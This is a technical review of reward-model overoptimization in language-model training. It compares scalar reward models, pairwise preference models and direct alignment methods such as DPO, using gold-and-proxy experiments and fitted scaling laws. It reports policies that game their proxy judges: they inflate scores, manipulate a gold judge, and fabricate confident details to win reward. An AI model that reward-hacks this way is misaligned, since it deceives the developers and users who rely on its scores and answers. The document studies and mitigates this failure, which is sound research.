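# Overoptimization of pairwise preference models, compared with scalar reward models and direct alignment

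## How gold-and-proxy experiments measure overoptimization

Developers commonly train a language model using a learned judge, a second model trained on examples of human preference to grade answers in place of people. If this training goes too far, the judge's ratings keep rising while the true quality of the answers stops rising and then falls. This decline is called overoptimization. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. Researchers also use the term reward hacking for behaviour that raises the judge's ratings without raising true quality.

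In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Human raters found that the summaries got better at first and then worse as the team optimized further against its judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained three language models against judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that scored each answer from 0 to 9. Most of the trained models reached a 9 from the judge used in training. But their scores from a much larger judge, which Liu and colleagues treated as the standard of quality, were falling by the end of training, whatever the size of the training judge.

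Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, describe how overoptimization happens. A preference dataset covers a small part of the prompts a language model can receive and the answers it can produce. Outside that part, the data doesn't constrain the preference model to match human preference. Training then steers the language model towards answers that the preference model overvalues, so errors that might have averaged out over random answers grow instead.

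Researchers call the language model being trained the policy because, mathematically, it is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The reference policy is the model that training starts from, usually one fine-tuned on example answers.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

Preference data consist of prompts, each with two answers and a label for the better one. The labels are noisy: in the Reddit project, researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. A judge that learns from such data therefore needs to return a probability. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), and derives the probability that y beats a rival y′ from the gap between their scores:

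P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them.

A scalar reward model is a network that reads a prompt x and one answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Stiennon and colleagues built theirs by adding one numerical output to a fine-tuned language model and minimizing the loss −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the answer the rater chose and y_l is the one the rater rejected. The loss decreases as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

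A pairwise preference model reads the prompt and both answers together, and returns the probability P(y ≻ y′ | x) directly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the order of the answers doesn't matter, so that P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y | x). The probabilities are otherwise unconstrained. They need not come from a single score for each answer, so the model may represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which no set of scores can reproduce. In practice, a network may also respond to an answer's position, so *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in production, randomizes the position of the better answer when training its pairwise model.

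Pairwise judges are language models that read two answers and name the better one in text. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one that also writes out its reasons. As baselines, they trained a scalar and a pairwise reward model from the same 7-billion-parameter language model on the same data, and found almost no difference in accuracy: 69.4% against 69.2% on creative writing, 84.8% against 84.6% on mathematics, and 69.4% against 69.6% on code. However, accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicts what happens under optimization, as Liu and colleagues (2026) found when they trained policies against judges that had performed similarly on such a test.

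### What "pairwise" can refer to

Writers apply the word "pairwise" to four parts of the process, which causes some confusion. Data are pairwise when each label compares two answers. A training loss is pairwise when it depends on the difference between two scores. A model is pairwise when it takes both answers as input together. A reward is pairwise when it comes from comparisons, for example when an answer's reward is the fraction of other answers it beats. A scalar reward model is normally pairwise only in its data and loss. Once trained, it scores each answer alone, and the policy receives that score as its reward.

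In one experiment, Liu and colleagues computed the reward from comparisons. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, a pairwise judge compares them with one another, and each answer's reward is its win rate within the group. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so the judge does far more work than if it scored each answer once, and training took roughly six times as long. The average win rate within a group is the same however good or bad the answers are, so the average training reward does not rise as the policy improves. Liu and colleagues therefore had to measure progress by comparing the policy with a fixed outside model, GPT-4o.

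Developers can choose the type of preference model separately from the way they compute the reward. *CharacterFlywheel* trains a scalar and a pairwise model on the same preference data, but uses only the scalar scores to guide reinforcement learning. The pairwise model helps compute win rates afterwards. A developer could also rank a group of answers by their scalar scores and use each answer's win rate within the group as its reward. The reward would then come from comparisons, even though no model took two answers as input together.

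### The experiment, step by step

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) explain in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* why using human raters to measure true quality for an overoptimization curve is expensive. An accurate estimate of preference takes many labels, the differences to be detected are small, and fitting a curve takes many measurements. They used a large model in place of the human raters, and later researchers have largely kept their design.

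The experimenter first trains or chooses a gold judge, the model whose judgments will count as the truth. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from earlier work with human labels. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used an 11-billion-parameter pairwise judge trained from public preference datasets. More recent experiments use much larger off-the-shelf models. For example, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

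Next, the gold judge labels pairs of answers in place of human labelers. Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 comparisons this way and always marked the answer with the higher gold score as the winner. They had also tried drawing the labels at random according to the gold judge's confidence, which gave noisier results.

The experimenter trains the proxy on these labels. The proxy is usually a much smaller judge than the gold judge, and Gao and colleagues' proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Their training data included which answer won each comparison but not the gold scores, which mimics the situation of a developer who has human choices but no access to the values behind them.

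The experimenter then trains the policy against the proxy alone. At intervals, the experimenter saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, and uses the gold judge to rate its answers. The overoptimization curve plots these gold ratings against the amount of optimization. Plotting the proxy's ratings on the same graph shows where the two diverge.

| Experiment | Gold judge | Proxy | What the gold judge reports |
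|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Scalar, 6B parameters | Scalar, 3M to 3B | Average score |
| Tang and colleagues | Pairwise, 11B | Pairwise, 770M | Win rate against a fixed policy |
| Liu and colleagues, main runs | gpt-oss-120b, scoring from 0 to 9 | Single-answer scores, 1.7B to 14B | Average score |
| Liu and colleagues, pairwise runs | gpt-oss-120b, comparing two answers | Pairwise, 8B | Win rate against GPT-4o |
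| Aouad and colleagues | Scalar, 70B | Scalar, 0.6B to 4B | Gain in score over the reference policy |

The vertical axes of these curves differ. Scalar scores have no natural zero, so Gao and colleagues shifted them so that the starting policy averages 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A win rate lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the opponent. Tang and colleagues measured theirs on 2,048 prompts against a strong opponent, a policy trained directly on the gold judge's preferences. They caution that their curves are not directly comparable with Gao and colleagues' 2022 curves. The two experiments also used different tasks, language models and training algorithms, so differences between a scalar curve and a pairwise one cannot be attributed to the form of the judge alone.

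### What the gold judge costs in realism

Human labellers sometimes pick an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment cannot detect this failure if it replaces people with a model and treats the model's labels as truth. They also warn that reward models correlate with one another. If the proxy and the gold judge share a blind spot, the gold curve will not show a policy exploiting it. A policy may also manipulate the gold judge itself, as Liu and colleagues found when they read the answers of some policies with very high gold scores.

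Another simplification is the use of labels without noise. Aouad and colleagues partly tested its effect by drawing labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of their 300,000 labels. The relation they had found between the amount of preference data and the best attainable gold score persisted, with a slightly looser fit. The noise still came from a formula, and they leave a test with human preferences to future work. The Reddit summaries of 2020 therefore remain useful evidence, although the models were small, because people graded them and the rise and fall in those grades cannot be an artefact of a gold model.

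### KL distance

The horizontal axis has to show how much optimization has taken place. The number of training steps will do within a single experiment, and Liu and colleagues use it. The more common choice is KL distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained policy π from the reference policy π_ref. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, define it for a prompt x as

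D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y ∼ π(·|x)} [ log ( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

For a given prompt, the KL distance is an average over answers drawn from the trained policy. The quantity averaged is the logarithm of the answer's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Natural logarithms give the distance in nats. Experimenters also average over prompts, and they estimate the result from samples because a language model has too many possible answers to list.

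Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives each with probability 0.5. Training moves the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The KL distance is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. The KL distance in the other direction, which averages over the reference policy's answers and inverts the ratio, is 0.51 nats. The distance also depends on the starting point. If the reference policy had given A with probability 0.01, the same final policy would be about 3.8 nats away, because training would have made a rare answer common.

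### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to optimize against a proxy is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the policy. The experimenter draws n answers from the reference policy, scores each with the proxy and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means more optimization. The method suits scalar models, which need only n scores. A pairwise model doesn't directly produce a single ranking, and comparing every pair among 1,000 answers would take 499,500 comparisons, so the experimenter has to use a tournament or compare each answer with a smaller set of answers.

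Best-of-n also has a convenient formula for its KL distance:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the KL distance between the best-of-n policy and the reference policy, let u be the probability that a fresh answer from the reference policy scores lower than a given answer. If ties and repeats are negligible, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw from the reference policy. For the best of n draws, its density is n·u^(n−1), which is also the ratio of the best-of-n policy's probability to the reference policy's. The KL distance is therefore the average of log n + (n − 1) log u over best-of-n answers. The average of log u is −1/n, so the distance is log n − (n − 1)/n.

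The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the initial policy is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000, which corresponds to about 10 nats, so taking sixty times as many samples as n = 1,000 adds only about 4 nats.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also lists it as a bound, though many papers treat it as exact. The formula is close to the true distance when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, as with long free-form text. With only two equally likely answers, the true distance cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. On a task with short answers, a curve drawn from the formula may therefore place its points too far to the right.

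### Three views of pairwise judges

Researchers disagree about how these curves change when the judge compares two answers. Some think the curves look much the same, since Tang and colleagues optimized against a pairwise proxy and saw the gold win rate rise and then fall on all four of their datasets. Others think comparisons resist exploitation, and Munos and colleagues name the potential to avoid reward hacking as an advantage of optimizing preferences directly. Still others think pairwise models are easier to exploit, because they don't have to judge every pair using a single score per answer, so they can make a separate error on each pair.

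## The curves for scalar reward models

Researchers who compare pairwise judges with scalar ones usually start from the curves that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022. Gao's team used the set-up of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Most of their policies had 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 90,000 comparisons and held out another 10,000 to check how well each proxy predicted the gold judge's choices.

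The team optimized against each proxy using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes small adjustments to the policy that raise the probability of high-scoring answers. In the main runs, the team did not penalize KL distance from the starting policy.

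With both methods, the average gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. These smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts, and the scores for single prompts are much less orderly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy chose "A sponge" from 10 samples, which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples it chose a sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 it chose a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, slightly higher than that of the correct answer.

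### The two fitted forms

Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against d = √KL, because KL distance behaves like a squared distance. With R for the gain in average gold score over the starting policy, their formulas are:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α determines the initial gain and β determines how fast further optimization erodes it. Their values depend on the method and the proxy. The two methods need separate curves partly because reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance than best-of-n for a similar change in scores.

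Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several against the data, rather than deriving them from a theory. They tested the best-of-n formula more strictly, settling on it with data up to n = 1,000 and then sampling up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the new gold scores well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the start of training. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes this flaw, but the resulting formula extrapolated much worse. The team found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own scores, which eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.

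### Where the curves peak

The peak is the point where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, R = αd − βd², so the slope is α − 2βd and the peak lies at

d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, R = αd − βd log d. The slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak therefore lies at

d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = β · exp(α/β − 1)

The table below gives an example with illustrative coefficients that don't come from any experiment. They are α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

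| KL distance (nats) | d | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.92 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| 55 | 7.4 | out of reach | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | out of reach | 1.40 |
| 403 | 20.1 | out of reach | 0.00 |

The best-of-n curve is a symmetrical arch that returns to zero at twice the value of d at its peak. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the value of d at its peak.

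The peak's position is also much more sensitive to β in reinforcement learning, because β appears inside an exponential. If β falls by 10% in the example, the best-of-n peak moves from 4 to 4.9 nats, while the reinforcement learning peak moves from 55 to 106. A small error in the fitted β can therefore put the predicted peak far from the real one.

The number of samples needed limits how far best-of-n can optimize in practice. Reaching a peak at 4 nats takes about 150 samples per prompt. Halving β would move the peak to 16 nats, which would take about 24 million. An experiment with a good proxy may therefore run out of samples before the gold score starts to fall, so a best-of-n curve that doesn't decline is weak evidence that the proxy is safe to optimize further.

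### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. With the policy and the data held fixed, Gao and colleagues found that both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for every proxy, and only β fell as proxies grew. In the formula, lowering β with α fixed makes the peak later and higher.

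More preference data also raised gold scores and reduced the decline, though the coefficients followed no clear trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold judge's choices barely better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over 8,000 gave a substantially higher one.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, confirmed with newer models that more data helps. They trained scalar proxies of 1 to 2 billion parameters and used the average score from two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold score. Both scores were on a common scale, so the team could calculate what share of the proxy's gain had no matching gain in gold score. In best-of-64 sampling, the share was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000.

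Policy size had little effect on overoptimization when Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. The experiment covered only two sizes, so it can't rule out a trend at larger scale.

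### Which errors make the gold score fall

Optimizing against an imperfect proxy does not always reduce quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. This proxy still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample cannot lower the expected quality.

Random error need not cause a decline either. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then raises both on average, in proportion to their variances, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but does not fall. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold score, an average of 80% of any rise in the proxy score comes from the gold score.

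Gao and colleagues concluded that this kind of noise could explain the early gap between the two scores but not the decline. They attributed the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

Their argument depends on the noise being normal or tightly bounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) tested heavy-tailed noise, in which very large errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. The simulations added this noise to a true value and selected the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 samples. The true value had twice the standard deviation of the error, so it accounted for most of the variation in ordinary samples. With lognormal or Student's t errors, the true value of the selected sample still rose and then began to fall in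 five of six cases, at around 100 to 1,000 samples. A few extreme overestimates can therefore produce this rise and fall without any shift away from the training data.

### Ensembles as a test

If the decline comes from overestimates that only one proxy makes, a second proxy with different errors should reveal them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this with groups of five proxies in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They trained all five proxies in a group on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

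The team combined the five scores in three ways:

- the mean of the five scores;
- the lowest of the five scores;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the five scores, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

Averaging the proxies' scores offers little protection against overrating an answer, because one very high score can still pull up the mean. Using the lowest score avoids overrating the answer as long as at least one proxy does not overrate it.

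Coste and colleagues reproduced the general pattern of the 2022 curves with single proxies on openly available models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and their gold judge had 7 billion. They ran each experiment with clean labels and again with 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human raters. They needed the noisy labels to show the pattern under best-of-n, because the decline in gold score was otherwise hard to observe within their limit of 12,500 samples.

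With 44-million-parameter proxies, using either the lowest score or the variance penalty removed the decline in gold score under best-of-n sampling. Using the mean still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with single proxies on clean labels and about 75% higher on noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it completely.

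When the policy optimized the mean of the five proxies on clean labels, the variance of their scores almost tripled during training. On noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimized the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Optimization was therefore moving the policy towards answers on which the proxies disagreed, as one would expect if errors in individual proxies cause the decline.

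The size of the variance penalty's benefit depends on the metric. With noisy labels, answers chosen with the penalty had an average gold score about 75% higher than answers chosen by single proxies, but beat them in only 58% of comparisons. A win rate doesn't measure how much better an answer is, which makes scalar and pairwise curves even harder to compare.

Ensembles can't remove errors that all their members share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that some reward hacking survived because every reward model in the ensemble made similar mistakes. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, such as those of Coste and colleagues.

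Using proxies with different pretraining doesn't guarantee protection against overoptimization either. Wang and colleagues scored each answer with two proxies, one built on a Qwen language model and the other on a Llama model, and trained policies on the lower score. Outside judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting policy's in 61% of comparisons, compared with 67% when training used a single proxy. The answers also grew to an average of 728 tokens.

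The same experiments give strong evidence that a proxy's specific errors shape what the policy learns. The Qwen and Llama proxies were trained on the same comparisons and were equally accurate on a test set. Wang and colleagues asked the trained policies about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Policies trained against the Llama proxy did so in 17% to 30%, but they also left most ordinary factual questions unanswered. Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy gave high scores to confident detail, while the Llama proxy gave them to answers that seemed diligent, such as those explaining how to look something up.

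Test accuracy did not reveal that difference, and Coste and colleagues found a similar problem with held-out loss. Among their five 44-million-parameter proxies trained on clean labels, the one with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss were equally robust, but these later results count against that.

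Retraining the proxy on the policy's latest answers attacks the problem from another side. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy in each and the coefficients unchanged, the reinforcement learning formula gives a gain of

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term, βd log k, grows more slowly with each added round. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. Overoptimization tended to shrink with each round, but some remained after the fourth. For most methods, the gold score improved more slowly after three rounds.

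### The 2026 law for data and divergence

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues proposed an answer in September 2026. Their law says that the attainable gain in gold score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data and K is the divergence budget, the largest KL distance the policy may travel. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit.

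The law comes from a simplified model in which each possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy does not depend on the rewards, but the trained policy can use the M comparisons to choose better answers.

The budget K sets the first limit on the gain. A standard inequality bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A policy that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate enough probability on the best answers to gain more.

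The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about other answers. At best, then, the policy picks the answer with the highest reward among about 2pM random draws, for an expected gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 samples each, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, while a curve based on √M explained 80.3% and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The √(log M) curve explained 98.9% of the variation for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxies and 97.2% for the 4-billion-parameter proxies.

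These results clearly rule out rapid growth with data. They support the square root less firmly. For the smallest proxies, a curve in log M without the square root explained 99.0%, which was not statistically significantly different from the result with it. On noisy labels, log M fitted those proxies slightly better. For the larger proxies with clean labels, the tests favoured the square root.

Gains from more data come slowly in either case. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a factor of 500, raises √(log M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues recommend that the divergence budget grow as log(pM), so each doubling of the data justifies about 0.7 nats more. The rule does not give the budget itself, since nobody measures p directly.

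### A plateau or a decline

With M fixed, the gain in the 2026 law rises with √K until K reaches about log M, then plateaus. The law has no term for a decline because the proxy in the theory scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the data. Its scores can be uncertain, but it does not systematically overrate the answers it ranks highest, so optimizing it never lowers the expected gold score. Real proxies overrate some answers, and their gold curves can fall below the plateau.

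Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of each curve's peak but gave no formula for the fall after it, so the 2022 formulas remain the better description of what happens when optimization continues past the peak.

In both accounts, reward first rises in proportion to √K, since the best-of-n formula gives R ≈ αd for small d. The peaks can also match. If α stays constant while the peak height α²/(4β) grows as √(log M), then β must shrink as 1/√(log M), and the KL distance at the peak, α²/(4β²), grows as log M, the rate at which Aouad and colleagues would raise the budget. This match is only algebraic, because Gao and colleagues found no clean trend in either coefficient as data grew.

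Whether gold scores fall also depends on how training restrains the policy. Wang and colleagues used a KL penalty in their reinforcement learning runs, and gold scores mostly levelled off. In one run, the gold score peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat while the proxy score kept rising. The share of the proxy's gain not matched by a gold gain grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end, so a proxy can stop being informative even when the gold score does not fall. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty, and they saw a small decline in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty.

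The data limit in the 2026 theory applies to any method of learning from the M comparisons, whether or not it fits a scalar score. A pairwise model trained on the same comparisons would have the same limit, provided that each answer's true quality is a single number. It could still get closer to that limit than a scalar model, or fall further below it when optimization goes too far.

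## The curves for direct alignment without a separate reward model

In direct alignment, the developer trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using a loss that raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), dates from 2023. In its usual offline form, the policy writes no new answers during training and no other model scores answers. Quality still rises and then falls, although there seems to be no proxy to exploit.

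### The implicit reward

DPO starts from the goal of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty: to maximize the average reward minus β times the policy's KL distance from the reference policy. The number β sets the price of moving away. For any reward r, this problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

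r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it sums over every possible answer. But Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. This leaves only each answer's implicit reward, β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π_θ is the policy in training. The implicit reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.

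Every policy is therefore also a reward model. It is scalar because it assigns each answer a single implicit reward. DPO therefore can't represent a cycle of preferences, even though its data and loss are pairwise.

### Three losses

For each comparison, the loss depends only on the margin m between the implicit rewards of the chosen answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l:

m = β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

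*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) expresses three methods in this form. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the margin m. Identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) apply different penalties to the same margin.

| Method | Loss | Loss at m = 0 | Loss at m = 1 | Loss at m = 3 |
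|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The SLiC loss is flat once the margin reaches 1, and the IPO loss rises beyond that point. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 means that training has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With β = 0.01 the factor is e¹⁰⁰, so a smaller β lets the policy move much further from where it started.

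### The measured curves

Rafailov and colleagues used the Reddit summarization task, with about 92,000 human comparisons. They fine-tuned open Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on example summaries, then trained each for one pass over the comparisons with DPO, IPO or SLiC. They used seven values of β to get a range of KL budgets, and also evaluated four intermediate checkpoints from each run. GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

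Unlike a gold judge, GPT-4 did not label the training data. People labeled it, so a fall in the win rate could partly reflect disagreement between them and GPT-4. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% also has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the pattern across runs is stronger evidence than any single point.

For all three losses, win rate rose and then fell as KL distance grew. Under loose KL constraints, most runs peaked in the first quarter of the pass, after at most 23,000 comparisons. The policy had not yet seen any comparison twice, so repeated data can't explain the decline. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall for DPO and SLiC with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on a dialogue dataset.

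At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference policy than the 6.9-billion-parameter model and began to overoptimize almost at once. The larger model was less prone to overoptimization, and with IPO it showed little or none. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made little difference and that larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks. The two findings are compatible because in direct alignment a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model.

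IPO ended at lower KL distances than the other two losses and overoptimized less. That advantage may not hold on other tasks. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with 20 versions of the DPO loss, including IPO and a hinge loss like SLiC's. None was significantly more accurate than plain DPO. Li compared final accuracy and did not plot quality against KL distance, so the results don't show whether IPO's curve is flatter.

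Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. A quadratic in √KL, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as √KL grows, but they don't show which of the two formulas describes it better.

Training statistics did not indicate where the win rate peaked. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the preferred answer tracked the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, which disappeared among models of the same size. Answer length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models, but penalizing length did not stop the win rate from rising and then falling.

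In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the summarization test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with a gold reward model replacing both the human labellers and GPT-4. With β = 0.01, DPO and most of the remedies they tried, apart from one based on a chi-squared penalty, peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. The decline therefore doesn't require a mismatch between labeller and grader. Tang and colleagues' experiments with a pairwise gold judge, in which offline IPO also rose and fell, support this.

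### How unseen answers gain probability

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to what a finite set of comparisons leaves undetermined:

1. The loss depends only on the margins between answers in the data. Halving the probabilities of both answers in a pair leaves their margin unchanged.
2. Probabilities must sum to 1, so if both answers become less likely, other answers must become more likely.
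3. Most of those other answers appear nowhere in the data, so nothing in training shows whether they are good.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one comparison, in which A beats B. C does not appear in the data. Let β = 1, and let the true quality of the answers be 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL distance (nats) | Average quality |
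|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.68 |
| First trained policy | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Second trained policy | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| Third trained policy | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.09 |

All three trained policies make A eight times as likely as B, so they have the same loss. IPO and SLiC also give them equal losses, because they use the same margin. An explicit penalty on KL distance would favour the first policy. If C were the best answer, the same drift would raise quality.

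The table shows what the loss permits, but training may not produce it. If training could adjust each answer separately, each update would multiply A's weight by some factor, divide B's by the same factor and leave C's unchanged, then rescale the three to sum to 1. Starting from the reference policy in the table, C would lose probability.

The result differs if the reference policy strongly favours B, for example with probabilities of 0.05 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.10 for C. Doubling A's weight and halving B's gives 0.10, 0.425 and 0.10, which rescale to 0.16, 0.68 and 0.16. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22, while C's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.16. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) has a theorem showing that one DPO update can move probability to other answers in this way, particularly to those that were already likely.

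With further updates, A would get most of the probability and C's would fall again, so a lasting drift must have another cause. One possible cause is that a neural network uses the same parameters for all answers, so an update that lowers one answer's probability also changes the others'.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the data allow a shift that preserves every margin, and every prompt has at least one unseen answer, infinitely many policies minimize the loss while giving probability to unseen answers. Their example has three answers and two contradictory labels, A over B and B over A. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B does no better on the loss than one that puts almost all of it on C, the unseen answer. The result doesn't establish that training will find such bad solutions.

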